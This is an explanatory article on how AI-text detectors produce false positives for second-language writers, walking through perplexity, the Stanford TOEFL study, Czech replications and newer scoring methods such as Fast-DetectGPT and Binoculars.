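# How detectors of AI-written and deceptive content misjudge people by language, name and nationality

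## How detectors decide, and what it means to rely on a proxy

Detectors of AI-written and deceptive content are programs that score texts, recordings and online accounts for being machine-made or deceptive. Editors run them on submissions, universities on essays, and social media companies on accounts. They miss some fakes and flag some genuine work. Wrongful flags may affect some people more than others, because many of the signs that detectors use, such as a turn of phrase, an accent, a name or a location, also reflect where a person comes from. Human judges rely on the same signs. Researchers disagree about how large this disparity is and whether current detectors still show it.

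NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who has written nonfiction professionally for more than 20 years. She sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who emailed back that several AI detection tools had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw had written all of it herself. The client told NPR that the result was not the deciding factor and that she chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw believes she lost the larger job, a full book proposal, because of the flag. She now avoids certain words, leaves out some commas she would once have kept, and misses using the em dash, a habit from journalism school.

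### From an item to a flag

The tools that flagged McGraw's sample work in roughly the same way. The program computes a number from an item, here a few pages of prose. The number may reflect how probable a language model finds the words (a predictability score) or come from a classifier fitted to labelled examples of human and machine text (a trained detector). Someone, usually the vendor, sets a threshold, and the program flags whatever scores above it. In *ChatGPT-polished writing boosts the risk of human-authored manuscripts being miscredited…*, Wang, Jairath and colleagues (2025) ran letters from a dermatology journal through the commercial detector GPTZero. For each letter, it returned a probability and a label, human or AI, with low, medium or high confidence. A user who sees only the label cannot tell how close the item was to the threshold.

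Five terms describe how well a detector works, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a class of 200 students hands in essays, and a chatbot wrote 20 of them.

- The **base rate** is how common machine-made items are in a group before any test. Here it is 20 in 200, or 10%.
- The **detection rate** is the share of machine-made items that the detector flags. If it flags 15 of the 20, the rate is 75%.
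- A **false positive** is a genuine item that the detector flags, such as an essay that a student wrote alone.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of genuine items that the detector flags. If it flags 9 of the 180 honest essays, the rate is 5%.
- The **share of wrong flags** is the fraction of all flagged items that are genuine. The teacher holds 24 flagged essays, 9 of them honest, so the share is 37.5%.

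Vendors tend to advertise the 5% false positive rate, but an accused student has more use for the share of flagged work that is honest, which is 37.5% here and rises as cheating becomes rarer.

To count false positives, researchers need texts they know to be genuine, so they usually use old ones. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors, at their standard settings, on manuscripts that clients had sent to an English editing firm between 2018 and 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. Log-rank flagged every manuscript, MAGE flagged 16.7%, and Binoculars flagged almost none. A false positive rate therefore applies only to a particular detector, threshold and kind of writing, and a figure for "AI detectors" in general means very little.

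In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her own 2019 book, and one detector gave a passage a 98.7% score for being machine-made. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that many detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, and that text from a model's own training data is unusually predictable to it. False positive rates may therefore be higher on published work than on new drafts by the same writers.

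### What a proxy is, and how a group trait gets in

These programs rely on a proxy, a trait that stands in for the thing one wants to know, because none of them observes the act of writing. Predictable phrasing is a reasonable proxy for machine authorship, since language models tend to write predictably, but it fails for people who also write that way. McGraw learned to do so in journalism school. Other people may do so because of their first language, in which case the errors are concentrated in one group.

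A system can use a group trait as an explicit input. A fraud-screening system, for example, might record nationality and add points to a person's score for certain nationalities. Anyone with access to that rule can see that nationality affects the score.

It can also enter through a correlated feature. Here the program has no field for nationality, but it uses something that varies with nationality or first language, such as phrasing or the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and roughly indicates its location. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it may go unnoticed.

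The trait can also influence a human judge. An editor who sees the author's name before reading a manuscript may take a stiff sentence as a sign of a chatbot, but see the same sentence as merely stiff under another name. These routes can also combine. If the editor runs only the submissions that look doubtful through a detector, the flags would be concentrated among the people the editor doubted, even if the detector treated every text alike.

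### Why deleting the field is not enough

Deleting the nationality field removes the explicit input but leaves the correlated features, which in written English contain a good deal of information about nationality. The evidence comes from native language identification, the task of inferring a writer's first language from prose in a second.

In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language model GPT-4o could identify the first language of people learning English from their essays. They used 450 essays, 50 from each of nine first languages, and masked the names of people and places, nationalities, and non-English words. The model was right for 88.9% of the essays, compared with 11% for random guessing. Mistakes in grammar and spelling account for only a little of this, since accuracy was still 85.1%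 after human experts had corrected the essays. Habits of phrasing survive correction. For example, one Hindi speaker kept introducing points with "As we know", and the model still predicted Hindi for that essay after the grammar was corrected. The researchers cautiously connect the phrase to South Asian classroom templates and Indian English.

A second experiment by the same group shows the mechanism more directly. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, put a sentence in front of each essay stating that a learner with a given first language, say Turkish, wrote the text that follows. They then had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, compute how probable each word (strictly, each word or fragment) of the essay is, given that sentence and the words so far. The score for a candidate language L is

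S(L) = Σ log p(wordₜ | sentence naming L, word₁ … wordₜ₋₁),

and the guess is whichever language gives the highest score. This got 92.0% right on 450 essays from the same learner corpus, and 96.0% on a set of essays from TOEFL, the English test for foreign students, although the model may have met some of those in training. Throughout, the essay stays fixed and only the stated first language changes, yet the probability of the essay changes with it. Predictability scores are built from the same word probabilities, so a background field passed to a language model along with a text could shift the score of that text without a word of it being different.

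In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Salle, 2023), GPT-4 correctly identified the writer's first language for 91.7% of TOEFL essays across eleven languages, without being trained for the task. It most often confused Hindi with Telugu, another Indian language, which suggests that it was partly detecting where people had learned English.

These conditions were favourable, because every writer was a learner, each language was equally common, and the answer was always on a short list. Edited professional prose is harder. Gayle and Shimaoka (2017), in *Evaluating the lexico-grammatical differences in the writing of native and non-native speakers*, trained an older type of classifier on abstracts from two paediatric oncology journals and reported 93.3% accuracy in separating authors in English-speaking countries from authors in Japan. But 2,665 of the 2,908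 abstracts came from the English-speaking countries, so labelling every abstract "native" would have given 91.6% accuracy. The classifier recognised 26% of the abstracts from Japan. Newer models do better on this sort of text. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained a language model to distinguish eight language backgrounds, including American and British English, from the titles and abstracts of research papers. It was right for 72.8% of papers from 2015 or earlier and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025. The trace is fading, but accuracy is still far above the 12.5% that guessing would give.

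The one effective way for writers to remove the trace of their first language is to have a chatbot rewrite their text. When Uluslu and colleagues had a chatbot paraphrase the learner essays, identification of the first language fell to 28.7%. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve the readability of the dermatology letters, GPTZero labelled 75% to 85% of the results as AI-generated. The two experiments used different prompts and texts, but a rewrite heavy enough to hide a first language is likely to be heavy enough to be flagged as AI-generated.

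Even if a text contains this information, a particular detector may not use it. But a vendor cannot prove that its detector ignores the information just by showing that it has no nationality field. Someone has to measure the errors for each group, which requires deciding who belongs to which group.

### Who counts as non-native

This literature tends to conflate five traits. Nationality is a legal status. Country of residence is where someone lives or works now. First language is the one a person learned first, and proficiency is how well they use a given language today. Accent is a pattern of pronunciation, which can persist in a completely fluent speaker and does not appear in writing.

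Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, found that linguists have no agreed definition of a native speaker. Some go by personal history, some by proficiency and some by identity, and many never say which they use. The paper gives an example profile of Amy, who was born in Hong Kong, moved to Toronto at two and spoke only Cantonese until preschool. English is now her strongest language, but she does not fully consider herself a native speaker of either language.

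Suppose Amy became a medical researcher in Toronto. Gayle and Shimaoka would have counted her as a native speaker, because they went by the country of the first author's institution. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists…*, also went by institution, but as a check they had a program guess each author's nationality from the name, which might well have made her a non-native speaker. Utami and Sasano had a language model guess the two most likely countries of origin from each author's name, and kept the author only if the institution was in one of them. They would probably have dropped Amy, or counted her as a Chinese speaker if she took a post in China. They concede that their labels are estimates and mention a nearly identical case, a researcher with a Chinese name who grew up in the United States.

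The dermatology study led to a dispute over using an author's location as a proxy for native language. Wang and colleagues had compared letters by authors in China, Korea and Japan with letters by authors in the United States, and called the first group non-native English authors. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) objected that many authors at American institutions grew up or trained elsewhere. *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) defended the address as a "first-order approximation" and recommended reading "nativeness" as the language a person uses in daily practice. Daily language is a defensible thing to study, but it is not the same as first language, and the study's data would not show whether a detector penalised the phrasing of Korean doctors in Boston.

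Liu and colleagues are more careful. They state that their grouping describes the country where an author works, and they note that if immigrant researchers in English-speaking countries use AI more than their colleagues, the measured gap between countries is too small. Their cut-off is still loose, since they count a country as English-speaking once 20% of its people speak the language.

Besides mislabelling people, comparisons of native and non-native writers can mislead because the groups differ in more than first language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, the Stanford study that made the issue widely known, compared TOEFL essays by Chinese students with essays by American eighth-graders, so age and task differed too. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, made a similar comparison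 in Czech, between learners who had studied the language for at least two years and native schoolchildren. Park and colleagues compared each manuscript with its own edited version, which holds author and topic constant. However, their data include only people who paid for editing and no native writers, so they cannot show a gap between the two groups. Such studies may disagree partly because they measured different people.

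### Actor, behaviour, content

A text detector scores a piece of writing, but an accusation based on that score is about the writer. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that a suspicious submission should end "in rejection, not an accusation". People who investigate online propaganda have terms for this difference. François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) distinguishes manipulative actors, who hide who they are and what they intend; deceptive behaviour, the techniques that make a few people look like many (bots, paid engagement, troll farms); and harmful content, the messages themselves. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* has since added distribution to this "ABC", and Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* has added degree and effect.

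The three kinds of evidence take very different amounts of time to obtain. On 11 September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a toxic chemical leak in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the story as a hoax, a judgement of content. Evidence that the accounts were working together came later, and the platforms and the US government took several more years to name the actor, the Internet Research Agency in Saint Petersburg. Anyone who wants to identify the actor within minutes will be tempted to rely on a location, a name or an odd turn of English, because these are usually available.

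Judging behaviour avoids some of these problems. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because, it said, the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts. It said it had not based the decision on what they posted, although later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs among the material. A platform can check whether fifty accounts publish the same message in the same minute without knowing what country anyone is from. But behaviour can still reflect group traits, since members of one community may share internet connections, news sources and slogans, which can look like coordination.

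## Predictability scores and second-language writing

The claim that text detectors discriminate against second-language writers grew out of work on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Early detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship. Second-language writers may score low because they have fewer words to choose from, but they also make more mistakes, which raise perplexity. Measurements of the net effect in English and in Czech gave opposite results.

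### How perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score a finished text of N tokens, a program looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the logarithms, averages them and reverses the sign:

H = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | token₁ … tokenᵢ₋₁)

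Al Ali and colleagues, who ran the Czech study, call H the entropy of the text. Perplexity is its exponential, e^H. The two rise and fall together, so a detector can use either. Intuitively, perplexity is a weighted average of how many options the model is choosing between at each word (*Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing*, 2020).

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, so H is 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8. If the writer misspells the third word and the model gives that spelling a probability of only 0.001, H rises to 2.59 and the perplexity to about 13.4, although the other three tokens are the same.

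A smaller vocabulary has the opposite effect. If the writer spells everything correctly but replaces the second word with a more common one, raising the probability at that position from 0.25 to 0.5, the perplexity falls from 2.8 to 2.4, a much smaller change than the misspelling caused. A probability can't exceed 1, which limits how much a common word can lower the average, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero, so an unlikely word can raise the average without limit. In this example, about nine such substitutions would cancel out one misspelling.

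Each error matters less in a longer text. One misspelling of this kind raises the perplexity of a 300-token essay by only about 2%. But a single misspelling can lower the probability of several tokens. When Al Ali and colleagues looked at individual tokens in learners' essays, they found that the first piece of a correctly spelled word was often hard to predict and the remaining pieces were easy. In a misspelled word, the later pieces had low probabilities too.

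A detector that flags low perplexity will tend to pass learners who make many mistakes, because mistakes make text less predictable. The learners most at risk of being flagged are careful writers with a modest vocabulary, including those who run a spell-checker before handing in an essay.

Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it. A model with a larger vocabulary has more options at each step, which raises the score, so perplexities from different models are not comparable.

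### The 2023 study of English essays

The Stanford study *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* tested seven widely used detectors in the first months after ChatGPT's release: Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, OpenAI, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT. The researchers accessed the detectors on 15 March 2023. They ran them on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum, all from 2020 or earlier. For comparison, they used 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14, from a public dataset built for research on automated marking.

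On average, the seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with 5.19% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18.

All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which suggests that they were reacting to the same feature. If they had made errors independently at the same rates, all seven would have agreed on about three essays at most. The 18 essays also had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays, so perplexity is the obvious candidate. A student flagged by one of these detectors therefore could not rely on another for an independent check.

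The researchers then asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, and ran the detectors again. Perplexity rose, the average false positive rate fell from 61.22% to 11.77%, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. When they asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, perplexity fell and the share flagged rose from 5.19% to 56.65%.

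Each rewrite kept the original author and topic, so these experiments are better evidence about the effect of vocabulary than the comparison between the two groups is. The TOEFL experiment is the more convincing one. The enriched TOEFL essays were partly machine-written, yet the detectors flagged them far less often than the originals. Machine involvement cannot explain that drop, so the richer vocabulary probably does. The American essays were also partly machine-written once ChatGPT had simplified them, so some of the flags they received may have been correct.

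Learners can no longer safely avoid a flag by polishing their writing with a chatbot. In the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, GPTZero labelled most of the ChatGPT-polished letters as AI-generated.

The Stanford researchers also looked for the pattern in professional writing. They measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for reviewers' ratings of the papers (p = 0.033).

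This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the essays. The researchers describe their tests as one-sided, meaning that they counted only evidence in the expected direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, which misses the usual 0.05 cut-off. The paper also doesn't report the size of the difference. With 1,574 abstracts, a difference can be statistically detectable but too small to push many of them over a threshold. The abstracts are also grouped by country of work, which doesn't reliably show a writer's first language.

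The study also tested the detectors on 31 college admission essays written by ChatGPT, and they caught up to 100% of them. After the researchers asked ChatGPT to elevate its essays with literary language, the detectors caught at most 13%. For fake abstracts that ChatGPT wrote from the titles of 145 student projects, asking for more technical language cut the detection rate from up to 68% to up to 28%. Perplexity rose in both cases. The detectors would therefore usually miss cheats who asked for fancier words, while flagging honest learners who wrote in plain English.

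The researchers strongly advised against using detectors to assess students, particularly non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, a doctoral dissertation (Liang, 2026), includes the study as a chapter with the same figures.

### What weakens the comparison

The gap of 56 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, even with only 91 essays in one group and 88 in the other. The bigger limitation is that every TOEFL essay came from a single Chinese forum, so the result is weak evidence about, for example, a Brazilian undergraduate or a Polish engineer. The researchers called the work a pilot study and asked for larger and more varied data.

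The differences in age and task between the two groups also matter. Park and colleagues object similarly to most of the research on the subject, arguing that when the groups write about different things in different styles, one group's higher score may have nothing to do with language proficiency.

The use of children's essays may have exaggerated the gap. Thirteen-year-olds misspell words, and misspellings raise perplexity, so some of the American essays may have passed because they contained mistakes. If so, adult native speakers with clean spelling would have had a false positive rate above 5.19%. The study also found a false positive rate near zero for genuine US college admission essays, presumably by native speakers, which suggests that this effect is small. But those 70 essays came from websites that offer examples to applicants, so the writing is probably livelier than that of a typical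 student.

Most of the seven detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to measure predictability, and the researchers did not know whether newer models would give the same result. They also did not test more elaborate methods, such as those that compare a text's probability with the probability of slightly altered versions, because few people used them at the time.

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) argues that people overreacted to the study by calling for a ban on detectors based on a small dataset. It cites two larger studies from 2024, both co-written by Hao, in which carefully built detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native speakers. Hao works at ETS, which runs the TOEFL and GRE tests. ETS has an interest in detection being possible, but it also has a very large number of genuine essays by native and non-native writers answering the same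 questions, which the Stanford group lacked.

### Czech learners and Czech pupils

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech, using detectors available in 2025. They used 450 essays by learners and 450 by native speakers in primary and secondary schools, chosen to match the learners' essays in length. The learners had more than 20 first languages between them, with Russian speakers making up 27% and Chinese speakers 16%. The researchers also compared 29 essays by proficient learners with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18.

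They computed entropy with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, because GPT-2 handles Czech poorly. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text as context and scored only what followed, up to 512 tokens.

The learners' essays had higher entropy than the pupils', 3.48 against 3.19, the reverse of the English finding. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 32 and 24. Among advanced writers, the figures were 2.97 for learners and 2.85 for native pupils, a difference that could easily be chance in such small groups. A detector that relied only on perplexity would therefore have been slightly less likely to flag learners of Czech than Czech children.

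The researchers then tested three kinds of detector. The first was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program that classifies a text by how often each word appears in it. The second was a version of RobeCzech, a Czech language model, that they trained to separate human from machine text. They trained both on published Czech writing, mostly journalism, and on GPT-4o's continuations of the same texts. The third was Plagramme, a commercial detector whose workings are secret.

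The table gives the false positive rates for naive Bayes, RobeCzech and Plagramme, in that order, and for a hypothetical detector that measures only entropy. This detector flags every text below 2.72, the midpoint between the mean entropy of GPT-4o's texts (2.14) and that of the human texts (3.30) in the published writing used for training. If scores follow a bell curve, as they roughly did in that material, it would catch about 98% of the machine texts and wrongly flag fewer than 2% of the human ones. Its column estimates how often the same threshold would flag other human-written texts, based on the means and spreads that Al Ali and colleagues report.

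| Genuine Czech texts | Mean entropy | Entropy threshold (estimate) | Naive Bayes | RobeCzech | Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 3.48 | 9% | 8.7% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Native pupils | 3.19 | 17% | 6.2% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
| Proficient learners | 2.97 | 24% | 24.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Native pupils aged 16–18 | 2.85 | 28% | 24.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–21 | 2.34 | 85% | 80.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% |

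None of the three real detectors consistently treated learners worse than native pupils. Naive Bayes flagged slightly more learners than pupils in the large groups, a difference that could be due to chance, and the same number in the small groups. RobeCzech flagged fewer learners than pupils in the large groups and more in the small ones.

The figures for RobeCzech come from a second attempt, because invisible characters had distorted the first. The detector initially seemed strongly biased against learners, flagging 47.6% of their essays and only 28.4% of the pupils'. But the researchers noticed that the pupils' files, unlike every other set of texts, contained non-breaking spaces, which keep two words on the same line. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the rate for pupils rose to 57.6%, above that for learners. RobeCzech had apparently learned to treat rare characters as a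 sign of a human author. The researchers retrained it on texts with random symbols and odd spacing inserted, which gave the results in the table.

Any comparison of two essay collections runs this risk, since collections differ in how people typed, copied and stored the files. The Stanford essays came from a web forum and a competition dataset, so the same kind of accident could have affected that comparison.

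The finding of "no systematic bias" is also less reassuring for some of these detectors than for others. RobeCzech wrongly flagged about a third of the learners and more than a third of the pupils, so it was too inaccurate to use on either group. Plagramme is the only one of the three that a school might reasonably consider. It flagged 2 of 100 learners and 1 of 100 pupils, but two flags in a hundred are compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 7%. These results are enough to rule out a gap like the one in the Stanford study, but not a difference of a few percentage points. The researchers picked Plagramme after an informal survey because it did well on their texts, and the company gave them access to its system, so other commercial products may do worse.

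In the entropy column, genre matters far more than first language. The hypothetical detector would flag about 9% of learners' essays and 85% of genuine thesis abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. Academic abstracts use set phrases and few surprising words, whoever writes them. Genuine Wikipedia articles had nearly the same low entropy, 2.4, probably because the model was trained on Wikipedia. A threshold that suits journalism is therefore wrong for most other kinds of writing. Researchers had known since 2019 that raw probability varies too much between genres to serve as a test by itself. Later predictability scores are designed to correct for this, for instance by comparing a text's probability with the probability expected from a second model.

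Al Ali and colleagues also tested whether their detectors were measuring perplexity indirectly. Within each set of texts, they calculated the correlation between the texts' entropy and each detector's scores. The average correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.2, so entropy accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in scores. The researchers conclude that current detectors can work without relying on perplexity.

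Another result supports this for Plagramme. The average entropy of thesis abstracts barely changed after ChatGPT arrived (2.34 before, 2.33 after), but the share that Plagramme flagged rose from 4% to 11%. If some students had begun to use chatbots, as seems likely, Plagramme was detecting something that average entropy missed. The correlations alone are weaker evidence. When a detector gives nearly every genuine essay a score close to zero, the scores vary so little that their correlation with entropy may be low whatever the detector uses.

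### Why both studies can be right

The Stanford study used GPT-2, so Al Ali and colleagues ran their Llama-based measurement on its essays to check whether a newer model would give the Czech pattern in English too. The TOEFL essays had a mean entropy of 2.50 and the American essays 2.99, so the gap in English is real for these texts, and its direction is the same with either model. The gap is also larger in English, where the groups differ by rather more than one standard deviation, than in Czech, where they differ by about half of one.

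Al Ali and colleagues explain the difference by the two effects in the worked example. Learners' limited vocabulary lowers entropy, and their errors raise it. They suggest that vocabulary has the larger effect in English, but that errors do in Czech. Czech has a more complex system of word endings, which change with case, number and gender, so learners have many more opportunities to get a word wrong.

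Errors could plausibly explain the learners' higher entropy. If each error had the same effect as the misspelling in the worked example, about five additional errors per hundred tokens would produce the whole Czech gap of 0.29, and fewer would be enough if each error affected several tokens. The learners' essays did contain frequent errors, but the researchers looked closely at only a selection of texts and did not count errors across the two groups, so the explanation remains a well-supported guess. The obvious test would be to correct the learners' grammar without changing their vocabulary. If the explanation is right, their entropy should then fall, perhaps to below that of the pupils.

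The language may matter less than how advanced the learners are. As people learn, they make fewer errors, which lowers perplexity, but their vocabulary grows, which raises it. The net effect could go either way, and the evidence conflicts. In the Czech data, entropy fell from 3.48 among ordinary learners to 2.97 among proficient ones. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) cites work by Cong in which texts also became more predictable to the language model BERT as their writers became more proficient.

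Tang and van Hell (2024), in *Learning to Write Rationally*, found the reverse in English. They used GPT-2 to score the predictability of 11,000 TOEFL essays, 1,000 for each of eleven first languages, and 400 essays by native speakers. The least proficient writers' essays were the most predictable, and predictability fell toward the native level as proficiency rose. This fits the Stanford finding, but the comparison with native speakers needs caution because the native essays came from a different collection and the reported gap is hard to believe. It would make each of the weakest writers' tokens about sixteen times as probable as a native speaker's.

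The differences among the learners in Tang and van Hell's data are more useful, since all of those essays came from the same test. The exact sizes of these differences may be unreliable too, but at all three proficiency levels, German speakers wrote the least predictable English and Telugu speakers the most predictable. A detector based on perplexity might therefore treat a German-speaking applicant much like a native speaker and flag a Telugu-speaking applicant with the same exam grade. A single false positive rate for "non-native writers" would hide this difference.

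The two studies measured different people writing in different languages, so their results don't contradict each other. The Stanford researchers showed that detectors in March 2023 very often flagged one group of English learners, probably in large part because their writing had low perplexity. Al Ali and colleagues showed that low perplexity is not a general property of second-language writing. Neither result is enough to tell whether a detector is unfair to, for example, Vietnamese students writing in French.

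### Perplexity in a controlled exam

Perplexity is still informative when the conditions are narrow enough. Hao built detectors for two GRE essay questions, using GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of each essay and each of its sentences. Hao then trained a classifier to separate 200 human essays from essays by seven OpenAI models, including GPT-5, with 400 from each model.

Hao measured the detectors' accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine essay a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Detectors did well on essays by the model whose essays they were trained on. Those trained on essays by GPT-4 or one of several related models also consistently scored above 0.8, and often above 0.9, on essays by the others in that group. They did worse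 on essays by GPT-5 and o4-mini, which resembled each other but had little in common with the other models' essays. A detector trained on essays from every model did well on all of them.

A testing organisation has two advantages over a teacher who pastes an essay into a detection website. Everyone in an exam answers the same question under the same time limit, so factors other than authorship cause less variation in perplexity. The organisation can also train its detector on genuine essays from people who take the exam, including second-language writers.

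Even so, Hao's results do not establish that such a detector would be fair. AUC measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of essay overall, not the false positive rate at the threshold an exam board would choose. Hao does not break the results down by first language, and the test set contained only 100 human essays. Hao accepts that detectors may make more errors with second-language writers and recommends supplementing detectors with other evidence, such as keystroke records.

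### The Stanford essays, tested again

The most direct evidence of change since 2023 comes from Al Ali and colleagues, who ran the Stanford essays through a newer detector, Plagramme. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. In 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.22% of the TOEFL essays, and even the best of them flagged 48%.

This is a considerable improvement, though the result may slightly overstate Plagramme's accuracy, because the Stanford group published its data in 2023 and any vendor could have used those essays in training. A detector that wrongly flags almost one in four learners and no native pupils is still unusable in a classroom that contains both.

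The researchers replaced all unusual spacing with ordinary spaces before this test, so invisible characters cannot have caused the gap. Perplexity apparently cannot explain it either. Among these essays, the correlation between entropy and Plagramme's score was close to zero and, if anything, slightly positive. If the detector penalised predictable writing, the correlation would be negative. The learners' essays were more predictable than the pupils', but Plagramme seems to have flagged them for some other reason.

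## What newer detectors respond to

Plagramme flagged 23% of the learners' essays from the Stanford study, although Al Ali and colleagues found that its scores did not follow perplexity. Moving away from perplexity therefore does not by itself remove the gap. Most newer detectors use one of two designs. Some compare the probability of a text with a second quantity, to allow for writing that is predictable whether a person or a machine writes it. Others learn the difference between human and machine text from labelled examples. Findings from 2025 and 2026 differ on how these detectors treat second-language writers, largely because researchers set thresholds differently and tested different kinds of text.

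### Scores that compare two probabilities

Suppose a sentence appears in 8 of every 10,000 essays that chatbots write on some topic, and also in 8 of every 10,000 essays by people. It is a stock phrase and is not evidence of who wrote an essay. A second sentence appears in 4 of every 10,000 chatbot essays and 1 of every 10,000 human essays. Chatbots use it less often than the first, but four times as often as people do, so it is some evidence of a chatbot. A detector that considers only what chatbots tend to write will wrongly rank the first sentence as more suspicious.

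The quantity that ranks the two correctly is the likelihood ratio,

Λ(x) = p(x | machine) / p(x | human),

where x is the text. It is 1 for the first sentence and 4 for the second. Among all tests that wrongly flag a given share of human texts, the one that flags the highest ratios catches the most machine text. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, uses the ratio to explain why perplexity penalises fluent people. A perplexity score keeps a stand-in for the top half, the probability that a language model gives the text, and drops the bottom half. Anyone who writes conventionally then gets a machine-like score, even if most people writing that sort of text would have put it the same way.

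The bottom half is hard to estimate because people write in so many ways. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, two widely used open detectors, instead estimate how predictable a text would normally be in the same context, which is easier.

Fast-DetectGPT works through a text token by token. At each position, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The program takes the log probability of the token that the writer used and subtracts the average log probability of a token picked at random from the model's own predictions. It adds up these differences and divides by their expected spread:

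d = Σ (log p(tokenₜ) − μₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here μₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the log probability at position t. A high d means the writer kept choosing more likely words than a random pick would give, as chatbots tend to do.

For example, if the model gives three possible words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a word drawn at random with those probabilities has an average log probability of −1.04. The most likely word has −0.69, which is 0.35 above the average. After the phrase "on the other", the model might give "hand" a probability of 0.98 and one alternative 0.02. The average is then −0.10, and "hand" has −0.02, only 0.08 above it. On a perplexity score, "hand" is by far the more machine-like choice, but in the sum that Fast-DetectGPT computes, it counts for less than a quarter as much as the most likely word in the first example.

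Binoculars does something similar with two language models. It divides the average surprise of the text to one model (H in the earlier formula) by the average surprise expected for that model if the other model had picked the words. Suppose a thesis abstract and a chatbot's essay both have an H of 1.2. The abstract's set phrases leave little choice of words, so its expected surprise is also 1.2 and its ratio is 1.0. The essay's expected surprise is 1.6, so its ratio is 0.75. A lower ratio counts as more machine-like, so Binoculars can tell apart two texts that have the same perplexity.

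Smirnov tested whether this correction protects formal writers by comparing the scores of formal and informal texts, all written by people. The test measured the chance that a formal text scores as more machine-like than an informal one, so 0.5 means no bias. That chance was 0.675 for a plain probability score and 0.907 for Log-rank, which uses how high each actual word ranks in the model's list of predictions. It was 0.454 for Binoculars and 0.328 for Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT is therefore also biased, but in the opposite direction, since it tends to rate informal human writing as more machine-like than formal writing.

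When Smirnov restored the missing half of the ratio step by step, the preference fell steadily from 0.78 to 0.51. This is good evidence that omitting that half causes the problem, because nothing else about the score changed. Smirnov also tried a more literal version of the ratio, using a copy of GPT-2 trained on human writing for the bottom half. This removed the penalty on formal writers too.

With this correction, Binoculars can miss far more machine text than a trained detector. Smirnov set both to the same false alarm rate and tested them on text from generators absent from the trained detector's training data. Binoculars caught 15.9% of it and the trained detector caught 96.6%. A teacher who chose Binoculars to avoid wrongly flagging formal writers might miss most of the AI-written work.

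The correction also does not remove the effect of mistakes. A misspelling makes the text much more surprising but barely changes the program's estimate of how surprising it should be, so it still pushes the score towards "human". Fixing the misspelling reverses this. If this reasoning is right, Fast-DetectGPT should flag learners more often after someone has fixed their English.

### Classifiers trained on labelled text

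Trained detectors learn from texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. Hao describes two ways to build them. In the first, the developer chooses measurable features, such as sentence length, vocabulary or perplexity, and fits a classifier that weights them to separate the two groups as well as possible. In the second, the developer continues training an existing language model, often RoBERTa, on the labelled texts, so that it learns its own features. The second kind usually separates the groups slightly better, but it is opaque, and Hao warns that its accuracy may fall sharply on new questions, genres or chatbots.

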